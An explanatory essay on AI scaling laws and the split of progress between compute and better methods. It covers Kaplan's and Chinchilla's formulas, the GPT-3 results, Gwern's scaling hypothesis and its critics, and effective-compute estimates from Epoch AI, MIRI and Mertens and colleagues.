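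Sutton's cases best support the sufficiency claim, one of the three claims people make when they say compute drives progress. It holds that more compute is enough to reach a given ability with known methods. But the cases support it only partly. Chess comes closest, since the plan of searching and judging positions dates from 1950, although Deep Blue's team also added thousands of features. Go required a better search method, speech recognition required new statistical models, and AlexNet required its tricks. Sutton allowed for this when he wrote that the knowledge-based work proved a waste when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Finding that means took insight, even when it was a general method.

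The essay does not test whether large compute was necessary, but the later history of chess provides a test. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power. Large compute was therefore not necessary to run a program that strong, though it may have been necessary to develop one. Programmers had modern machines on which to test the modern programs, and the developer of Houdini, the top-rated program when Grace wrote, mentioned that fans had donated hardware for testing.

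"The Bitter Lesson" offers little evidence about the rate of progress, because it ranks kinds of method and doesn't measure how fast they arrive. If researchers had discovered Monte Carlo tree search, hidden Markov models and backpropagation ten years later than they did, general methods would still have beaten expert knowledge in all four fields. Sutton could have written the same essay, but AI might have been years behind. Someone who holds the insight-limited view can accept the whole lesson and add that the scarce insights are the ones that let a program use more compute.

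The lesson counts against the hope Hanson expressed in 2008 that people would supply AI with knowledge by typing it in. The president's council had already reached a similar view in 2010. *Designing a Digital Future* says that building knowledge bases by hand "has proved impractical" and offers as an alternative NELL, a Carnegie Mellon University project that collected facts from a billion web pages. NELL began with a small set of categories and examples, and each round took about four hours on a very large computer. By October 2010 it had gathered nearly 500,000 facts, at least 87% of them correct by the project's own estimate.

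## Scaling laws and GPT-3

In most of Sutton's cases the programs changed along with the machines, so it is hard to tell how far an old program would have got on new hardware. In scaling experiments, researchers keep the method fixed, train the same kind of network with increasing amounts of compute and data, and record how much it improves. Teams at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind ran such experiments between 2017 and 2022, and they are close to the test that the sufficiency claim needs.

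### Measuring a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss, or average prediction error, as a function of its size, its data or its training compute. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, 50% gives 0.7, and 100% gives zero. Researchers average this loss over a large sample of text that they kept out of training.

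To find the law, researchers train many models of different sizes and plot each model's loss against the compute used to train it. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. If the best models at each level of compute fall on a straight line, the relation is a power law, *L* = *aC*^(−*b*), where *L* is loss, *C* is compute, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the points. A larger *b* makes the line fall more steeply. Multiplying compute by *k* multiplies the loss by *k*^(−*b*) from any starting point on the line.

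Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found such lines in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and wanted to know what they would gain from more data and computing. Better network designs often depended on "unreliable epiphany", they wrote, whereas a company has more control over how much data it collects and how much computing it buys.

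They varied the amount of data and chose the model size to suit it. They shuffled a training set, divided it into samples that were each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the network that did best on unseen examples at each sample size. The experiments took the equivalent of about 50 years on one graphics chip.

In every field, the error fell as a power of the number of training examples, but at very different rates. The exponent was about 0.31 for images and 0.066 for language models that predict whole words. Halving the error on images would therefore take about nine times as much data, and halving the loss of the word models would take about 39,000 times as much. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and the team could not explain why the measured exponents were so much smaller.

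Hestness and colleagues also compared designs on the same task. Two quite different kinds of network for predicting words gave almost parallel lines. A better training procedure for models that predict single characters lowered the loss by about 5% across the range but left the slope nearly unchanged. They reported finding nothing that changed the exponent. On this evidence, a new idea brings a fixed percentage improvement, and any further improvement has to come from scale. But they had tested only a handful of designs, and all their word models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time.

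### The formulas for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for Transformers, in which the network can draw directly on every earlier token in the passage. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted three formulas:

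- *L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076, when only the number of parameters *N* limits the model;
- *L* = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095, when only the number of training tokens *D* limits it;
- *L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050, when only compute *C* limits it and the developer divides that compute well between size and data.

The last formula measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

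At one petaflop/s-day of compute, the compute formula gives a loss of about 2.66, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 7%. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, to 2.37, because 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰).

Over eight orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about the same percentage. This regularity supports the view that compute sets the pace of AI progress. But each step also takes ten times as much compute as the last. If compute grew only as fast as Moore's law, halving the loss would take forty years.

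Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to level off eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. They also found that their formulas contradict each other when extended far enough. They advised increasing data only as *C*^0.27 as the compute budget *C* grows. A loss limited by data would then fall roughly as *C*^(−0.03), more slowly than the *C*^(−0.05) of the compute formula, so at some point the compute formula gives a lower loss than the data could support. They estimated that this happens at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, but warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They guessed that a model at that point might have learned everything it can reliably learn from text.

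There is no accepted theory of how far the extrapolation can be trusted, so anyone who extends the line is relying on its having been straight so far. The team called the relations with size and compute "especially mysterious", and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear.

### Model shape and the kind of network

Kaplan and colleagues also tested how much a Transformer's shape matters. They held the number of parameters fixed and varied the number of layers, their width and other proportions. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. They concluded that performance depends strongly on scale and only weakly on shape.

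This evidence for the compute-paced view is weaker than it looks, because the line is so flat that making up a small difference in loss takes much more compute. With an exponent of 0.05, making up a 3% difference takes 1.03²⁰, or about 1.8, times the compute. A designer who finds the better shape therefore saves nearly half the compute for the training run.

The team also trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before the Transformer. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size did, but they fell behind on later tokens. An LSTM has to carry whatever it may need later in a running summary of the text so far. If a name last appeared 500 tokens ago, a Transformer can look back to it, while an LSTM can use it only if the summary still contains it. The kind of network therefore made a clear difference, and later researchers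 have estimated how much compute the switch to Transformers was worth. The finding that shape mattered little applies only within the Transformer design, which already gave the network direct access to earlier tokens.

### The Chinchilla correction

Training a Transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*. The same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict their own exponents, since the one for data is larger than the one for size. Kaplan and colleagues based the advice on learning curves, which showed that larger models needed fewer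 tokens to reach the same loss, so training a very large model and stopping early made better use of compute.

Other developers followed this approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, and both learned from about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice by training more than 400 models at DeepMind. They fitted the formula

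*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The middle term is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and the last term is the extra loss from limited training. To find the best division of a budget, one substitutes *D* = *C*/(6*N*) and sets the derivative with respect to *N* to zero. This gives

α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β,

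the point at which moving a little compute from size to data, or back, no longer helps. It follows that *N* should grow as *C*^(β/(α+β)) and *D* as *C*^(α/(α+β)). The fitted α and β were fairly close, which makes the exponents 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data. Two other ways of analysing the runs gave 0.49 and 0.50 for size, where Kaplan's team had 0.73. Size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, by roughly a factor of three each for ten times the compute.

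The exact exponents are less certain than the paper suggests. Its confidence interval for the 0.46 estimate runs from 0.454 to 0.455 and doesn't overlap with the interval for the 0.49 estimate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the data, challenged the published confidence intervals. All the estimates are still far below 0.73.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the earlier mistake to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually, and the final loss is best when the learning rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model and taken losses from partway through training to stand in for shorter runs. The learning rate was still too high at those points, so the losses were worse than those of shorter runs with schedules matched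 to their length. This distorted the comparison between model size and training length.

To test the new rule, the DeepMind team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but divided differently.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute | about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | the same |
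| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

The comparison is imperfect because the team also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and slightly changed how it split text into tokens, and because it had only two runs at this scale. But the gains are large, and a model with a quarter of the parameters takes much less compute to run. Another model of the time, MT-NLG, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. By the 6*ND* rule, its training used about 50% more compute than Chinchilla's, yet it scored worse on nearly every test given to both models.

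Chinchilla thus improved results at fixed compute through an insight, a better rule for dividing the budget, and needed no new hardware or new kind of network. It also qualifies the earlier scaling results as evidence that adding compute is enough, because for about two years developers who trained larger models by the known method wasted much of the compute they added. However, the team found the rule by training several hundred models, which few people could have afforded.

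### GPT-3

GPT-3 came out four months after Kaplan's formulas and tested them at a much larger scale. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept its design almost unchanged and made the network about 117 times as large. The only architectural change they reported was that some layers used only part of the preceding text. Training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws, had predicted that such a large model would show continued gains.

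The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is a flawed experiment because the training data changed along with the model's size. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) calls the two models functionally similar but reports that GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text and GPT-3 on 570. Brown and colleagues had also filtered the new text for quality and removed near-duplicates. They provided a better-controlled comparison by training eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of the same mixture. Apart from settings that have to change with size, such as the learning rate, these models differ only in size and therefore in training compute. Their loss stayed close to a power law in compute for two orders of magnitude beyond the earlier experiments.

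The team then tested the models on tasks it hadn't specifically trained them to do. In few-shot testing, the tester gives the model several solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters. In LAMBADA the model supplies the last word of a passage, in HellaSwag it picks the most sensible of four endings, and in Natural Questions it answers factual questions from memory.

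| Parameters | Petaflop/s-days | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.6 | 22.0% | 33.5% | 1.7% |
| 350 million | 7.4 | 40.4% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| 760 million | 16 | 63.2% | 51.3% | 7.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 28 | 57.0% | 54.9% | 9.7% |
| 2.7 billion | 55 | 78.1% | 62.9% | 13.2% |
| 6.7 billion | 139 | 79.1% | 67.3% | 17.0% |
| 13 billion | 268 | 81.3% | 71.3% | 21.0% |
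| 175 billion | 3,640 | 86.4% | 79.3% | 29.9% |

With one exception, every increase in size improved every score. But on HellaSwag, the gain for each tenfold increase in compute fell from about 19 points over the first seven models to about 7 points between the last two. Gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. The way compute was split between model size and training data may also have contributed, because the smallest model was trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 1.7. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model as large as GPT-3 should be trained on around 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times what GPT-3 got.

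Performance on arithmetic improved much more abruptly. The model with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right about half the time and nearly always failed on three-digit ones. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of the three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues checked whether it had memorised the answers, and found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

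Some abilities did not appear at any model size. None of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word. GPT-3 was right 51% of the time when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and guessing would give 50%. Systems trained for a single task still beat GPT-3 on many tests, including Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, GPT-3 did better than a specialised system that could look things up.

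GPT-3 was still the best single piece of evidence for the sufficiency claim up to that time. It used a known method with little added besides size and text, yet it could do things that smaller versions could not. It also answered factual questions without anyone having typed in the facts, which Hanson had once expected people to do.

### "The Scaling Hypothesis"

The independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) drew a much bolder conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. His "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Under the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, researchers must still discover the right algorithm for each part of the mind, and large amounts of compute help them look for it.

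Branwen's argument begins with the scaling curves, which had not bent at GPT-3, and then considers what a model still has to learn as its loss falls. He measured the loss in bits per character. An untrained model needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. Below that, even important abilities lower the loss very little. Suppose a text says that Janelle ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that always gets such pronouns right has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that guesses between "he" and "she".

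He estimated that people need about 0.7 bits, and reasoned that the remaining gap must come largely from passages where prediction takes common sense, causal reasoning or an understanding of other people's motives. A model that predicted every text as well as a person does would therefore need the same understanding as a person.

Branwen also had to explain why a network would learn general procedures instead of memorising. A table of answers is easier to learn than addition when there are only a few thousand sums, but addition becomes easier when the table would have to cover all the sums on the internet. He thought GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples had arisen in a similar way, since nobody had designed the network to do it.

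The essay's forecasts have a mixed record. Branwen expected further scaling by a factor of 100 to 1,000 to be possible and useful, and developers went on to train much larger models than GPT-3. But he doubted that many organisations would change their approach, and by 2022 three groups had published models with more parameters than GPT-3, including DeepMind, which he thought lacked the necessary belief in scaling. He also described the next step mainly as a move to trillions of parameters, whereas the Chinchilla results soon favoured smaller models trained on far more text. Branwen asked whether people would soon be discussing a system 100 times the size of GPT-3 that also handled video, learned by reinforcement and planned ahead. An editor's note from 2025 reads "Roughly, yes", but it appears on the site that published the forecast, so it is not an independent assessment. The system he described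 also combines scale with several other methods, so its arrival would not show that scale alone was enough.

One of Branwen's numbers appears to be wrong. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. But the 3.3 is log₂ 10, in bits, while the 1.73 comes from a formula like Kaplan's, which uses natural logarithms. In the same units as the 1.73, GPT-2's loss was ln 10, or about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. Under the scaling law, halving it would have taken a million times the compute. Branwen then forecast a loss of 1.24 for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute. That would be a fall of 28%, about as large as the fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The forecast loss is also well below 1.7, the level by which Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to have broken down.

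Branwen's remarks on timing are more useful for the dispute over what limits AI, because he concluded that people's willingness to try had been a tighter limit than hardware. GPT-3 used only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, and he put GPT-3's cost at about 5 million dollars. Some organisations could evidently have paid for a model like it earlier. He quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that the ideas had existed but researchers had lacked data, compute and then "conviction" that the combination would work. Moravec had described a similar gap, before 1990, between the hardware that existed and the hardware that AI programs got. If the compute in the largest AI systems depends on what people believe about AI, the price of hardware alone won't predict it.

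### Lower loss and better reasoning

The blogger nostalgebraist replied that a model's loss can fall without its reasoning improving. The scaling law predicts only the average loss over all tokens, and a model can reduce that average in many ways. Suppose predicting one token in a thousand takes reasoning. If a model learns to do this and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, its average loss falls by only 0.004. Another model could get the same reduction by learning a few more names and stock phrases.

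Branwen himself acknowledged that a model might spend all its capacity on surface detail, or that learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. He set these concerns aside because GPT-3 seemed to have worked.

The text that Kaplan's team used had 4.3 characters per token. At that ratio, GPT-3's loss of 1.73 per token is about 0.58 bits per character, already better than the 0.7 that Branwen gave for people. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from different text. But GPT-3 was plainly worse than people at reasoning, so it must have compensated by being better at something else, such as recalling names and phrases. Branwen's conclusion requires a model to match people on every passage, and an average loss can't show that.

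The GPT-3 results also show that loss and ability can be only loosely connected. Between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, compute rose nearly fourteenfold, so on Kaplan's exponent the loss should fall by about 12%. Over the same step, answers to three-digit addition problems went from almost never right to mostly right, while accuracy at comparing word meanings stayed near chance. Part of the jump in arithmetic may come from the scoring, which counted only exact answers. A model that gets each of three digits right 46% of the time gets the whole sum right about 10% of the time, and at 93% per digit it gets the whole sum right about 80% of the time. The underlying skill may therefore have improved more gradually than the scores. Kaplan and colleagues had warned before GPT-3 that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

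Chinchilla provides a more direct test, because it had a lower loss than Gopher on every collection of text compared. It also did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. But the four subjects on which it did worse included college mathematics and formal logic, and the four BIG-bench tasks on which it did worse included mathematical induction and logical arguments. Each of these tests is small, so chance may explain some of the results. Still, they fit what one would expect if nostalgebraist is right that prediction can improve without reasoning improving as much.

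By 2026 the doubt has failed as a forecast that systems built on language models would not learn to reason. The Olympiad results that Patel cited to Sutton count against it. But the developers of those systems had added reinforcement learning after pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The systems' success therefore doesn't show that a lower pre-training loss would have been enough, so the doubt still holds as a claim about what we can infer from loss alone.

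### One curve for each method

A scaling curve describes what happens when one method gets more resources. Hestness and colleagues measured recurrent networks for language in 2017. They could not have predicted from the slope of their curves that the Transformer, which other researchers introduced that same year, would make much better use of the earlier parts of a passage. Similarly, Kaplan's compute formula described the results of one way of training, and DeepMind later got more from the same compute budget by training differently.

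Loss falls predictably but slowly as compute grows, so even a modest improvement in method could match a large increase in compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a new method that lowers the loss by 5% at a given compute budget has the same effect as using about 2.8 times the compute, and one that lowers it by 10% has the same effect as using about 8 times.

Hestness and colleagues suggested a way to find such ideas with little compute. Since their lines ran parallel, a design that did better on a small dataset should keep its advantage on a large one, so researchers could do most of their searching at small scale. If this held in general, a shortage of compute would barely slow the search for better designs. But it holds only if a new design's line has the same slope as the old one's, and researchers have to train the new design at several scales to find out. They can't use the curves for existing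 methods to predict how much a new design would add before someone has invented it and trained it at those scales.

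## How much of the gain came from compute and how much from better methods

Developers changed their methods as they scaled up their models. To divide the credit for progress between compute and better methods, researchers need a common unit, and they have settled on compute itself.

### Effective compute

Suppose a new method matches an old one with a third of the compute. Its compute-equivalent gain is 3, because the old method would need three times the compute for the same result. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain. A developer who adopts the method and buys ten times as much compute has 30 times the effective compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses this definition and collects the attempts to measure the gain.

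The two factors multiply, so researchers divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. In the example, log₁₀ 30 is about 1.48, of which 1.00 comes from compute and 0.48 from the method, so compute gets 68% of the credit and the method 32%. If physical compute doubles steadily every *T* months and better methods steadily halve the compute requirement every *M* months, the methods' share is *T*/(*T* + *M*).

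The most direct way to measure the split is to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this in 2020 for SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) recounts. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware, which suggests that better software had helped about as much as better hardware over those two decades.

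With neural networks, half of this experiment is expensive because it requires training an outdated design with a modern amount of compute. Most researchers have therefore used records of existing systems.

### Two studies of image recognition

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published the first well-known estimate in 2020. They re-implemented 15 open-source image networks and measured how much compute each needed to do as well as AlexNet had in 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or by half about every 16 months.

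These were real training runs, but the share of the gain credited to better methods depends on the accuracy target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because early networks can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, methods seem to explain almost all of the gain. If no network of AlexNet's design could reach a certain accuracy however long it trained, the gain from later designs would be infinite.

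Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) fitted a scaling law with a time trend to many published results, which avoided having to choose a target. They estimated that better methods halved the required compute every nine months. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* gives their estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, so the plausible reduction in compute ranged from 1.8-fold to 6-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25–70% of the improvement in accuracy to methods, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data.

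### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They collected results for 231 models on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced its parameter count *N* and token count *D* with effective quantities that grow over time:

*N*_eff = *N* e^(*gt*) and *D*_eff = *D* e^(*ht*).

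Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *g* and *h* are the rates at which better methods increase the effectiveness of each parameter and each token. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so effective compute grows at the rate *g* + *h* when physical compute stays fixed. The halving time is ln 2/(*g* + *h*).

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the later NeurIPS paper, they got 6.1 months from the preferred formula and 7.5 months from all versions together, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. People usually quote the result as eight months, or about a threefold reduction in the compute needed each year.

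At this rate, methods would have become about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. The compute used in large training runs doubled about every six months, which Ho and colleagues round to a millionfold increase over the period. On a logarithmic scale, methods contributed 4.3 orders of magnitude and compute contributed 6, so methods account for about 42% of the gain and compute for about 58%. If compute had grown ten-million-fold, the shares would have been 38% for methods and 62% for compute.

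The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues observed no saving as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and they found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one. Later models also usually combined better methods with more compute, so formulas that divide the credit differently between the two can fit the data almost equally well.

They also divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. Suppose more compute alone would lower the error from 4 to 3, better methods alone would lower it to 3.5, and both together would lower it to 2.7. Compute contributes 1.0 if added first and 0.8 if added second, an average of 0.9. Methods contribute 0.5 if added first and 0.3 if added second, an average of 0.4. Compute's share is then 0.9/1.3, or 69%.

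By this calculation, larger models and datasets produced 60–95% of the improvement and better methods 5–40%. The shares were 81% and 19% from a recurrent network of 2012 to GPT-3, and 93% and 7% from an early Transformer of 2018 to GPT-3. They differ from the logarithmic split of 58% and 42% because they describe the fall in prediction error between two particular models, while the logarithmic split describes the growth of effective compute along a general trend.

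Ho and colleagues also estimated that the switch to the Transformer gave a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of all the gain from methods, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. They calculated that the Chinchilla rule gave a further factor of 2 to 4.

### Estimates for recent models

Since 2023, developers have improved models in many ways that a test of text prediction doesn't capture. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They then assumed that

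capability = *k* ln(compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To keep methods constant while estimating *k*, they compared models of different sizes within one family, since a developer normally trains a whole family the same way. This gave *k* = 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

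This design deals with the problem that compute and methods rise together, but only three model families had enough data. All three were Meta's Llama models, with four models in each family. The Llama 3.1 family gave a lower *k* than the others and an annual saving of about 20 times, compared with 4 and 5 times for the first two. The full range ran from no saving to 50 times a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a simpler method and got a much higher figure. For each of a series of capability levels on an index of ten benchmarks, it found the model that had reached that level with the least compute so far, then measured how fast this minimum fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold saving each year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Individual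 levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and the paper gives 20-fold as an overall guess, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Other evidence points to slower progress. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, objected that Ho and colleagues had assumed that all laboratories' methods were equally good at any one time. A comparison across laboratories overstates the usefulness of compute if those with the most compute also have the best methods, and understates it, giving methods too much credit, if the most efficient laboratories have less compute. In an Epoch AI survey, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, reports Whitfill's conclusion that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

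The table shows how the gain splits between compute and better methods at each rate if physical compute grows fourfold a year, the trend Ho and colleagues used. For Whitfill's slowest case, the table lengthens the eight-month halving time to 72 months.

| Estimate | Annual saving in compute | Methods' share | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill's slowest case | 1.1× | 8% | 92% |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7× | 27% | 73% |
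| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5× | 40% | 60% |
| Ho and colleagues, text | 2.8× | 43% | 57% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 56% | 44% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 62% | 38% |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 67% | 33% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 75% | 25% |

Methods thus account for between a twelfth and three-quarters of the gain. Their share also depends on how fast compute is assumed to grow. If compute only doubled each year, the methods' share under the 2.8-fold estimate would rise from 43% to 60%.

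Some estimates agree more closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8 months from Ho and colleagues, 6 months from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 7½ months from Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues took the falling price of using AI models and removed the part due to cheaper hardware. But a fall in the cost of running models isn't the same as a fall in the cost of training them, so some of this agreement may be coincidence.

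### Reaching an old capability and advancing the frontier

MIRI's figure is so high partly because it measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Measuring progress at the frontier instead requires knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach today's best results, and usually nobody has tried using them for that.

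Catching up is easier partly because later developers know that the goal is possible and sometimes how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example was DistilBERT, which, according to Epoch AI's survey, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute and leave out what was used to train the larger one. Distillation does reduce the compute a follower needs, but it can't show how a leader with no larger model to learn from would get further.

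The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first in the MIRI data to reach one of the higher levels, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less estimated compute. According to the analysis, the field had not discovered a tenfold improvement in that week.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models with unusually large training runs. When the author removed them, the weighted average was 44-fold a year and the median was still 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Two other factors still make recent training look more efficient than it was. Developers increasingly train for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and newer models often use more inference compute (the compute used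 while answering), which the analysis leaves out. The commenter still agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

The frontier rate is more relevant to the dispute over what limits AI, so the last two rows of the table probably overstate the share of the gain that came from better methods.

### Explaining differences and explaining growth

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They concluded that training compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, which seems to be the opposite of MIRI's conclusion. They left out reasoning models, which do much of their computation while answering.

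The paper measures performance on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of exam questions, by the log-odds of a model's score, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the fraction of questions answered correctly. It then models the log-odds as a sum of four parts: training compute, the period of release, the developer, and a remainder specific to each model. The period part represents progress that all developers share, and the developer part represents the "secret sauce" of the title.

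A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. Improvements in shared methods added 0.69 between the earliest and latest of three periods, the same gain as increasing compute about 7.5-fold (10^(0.69/0.79)). Nearly all of that gain came between the first period and the second. Over all three periods, the compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, shared methods therefore account for 19% of the combined gain and compute for 81%.

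Between the best models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while factors specific to the individual model subtracted 1.3. By this estimate, compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 was surprisingly inefficient for an OpenAI model.

This breakdown depends a good deal on the compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For the large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues used an outside website's estimates, which they describe as very uncertain. A commenter on the MIRI analysis puts GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a twentieth as much. With that figure and the same coefficients, compute contributes about 1.9 of the 2.5, still by far the largest share, and most of the model's apparent inefficiency disappears. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis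 without the website's estimates and again found that scale dominated.

Away from the frontier, however, the compute that major developers in the same dataset needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. After accounting for compute and date, Mertens and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as models at the 90th percentile to do equally well. The least compute needed at each date reflects the best developers' most efficient models, so it can fall far faster than shared methods improve.

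Over all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Shared progress explained between 3% and 10%, depending on which models the researchers included. These percentages refer to differences between models. If all developers adopted a better method in the same month, every new model would improve, but the method would explain none of the variation among them. Its effect would appear only when they were compared with older models. Shared progress can therefore explain little of the variation and still contribute a lot to growth over time.

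### Better data

All these accounts are also ambiguous about data quality, because *D* counts training tokens but not how good they are. If a developer replaces carelessly written web pages with good textbooks and the model learns more per token, the formula counts the gain as an improvement in methods. Ho and colleagues warned that they could not separate better data from better use of the same data.

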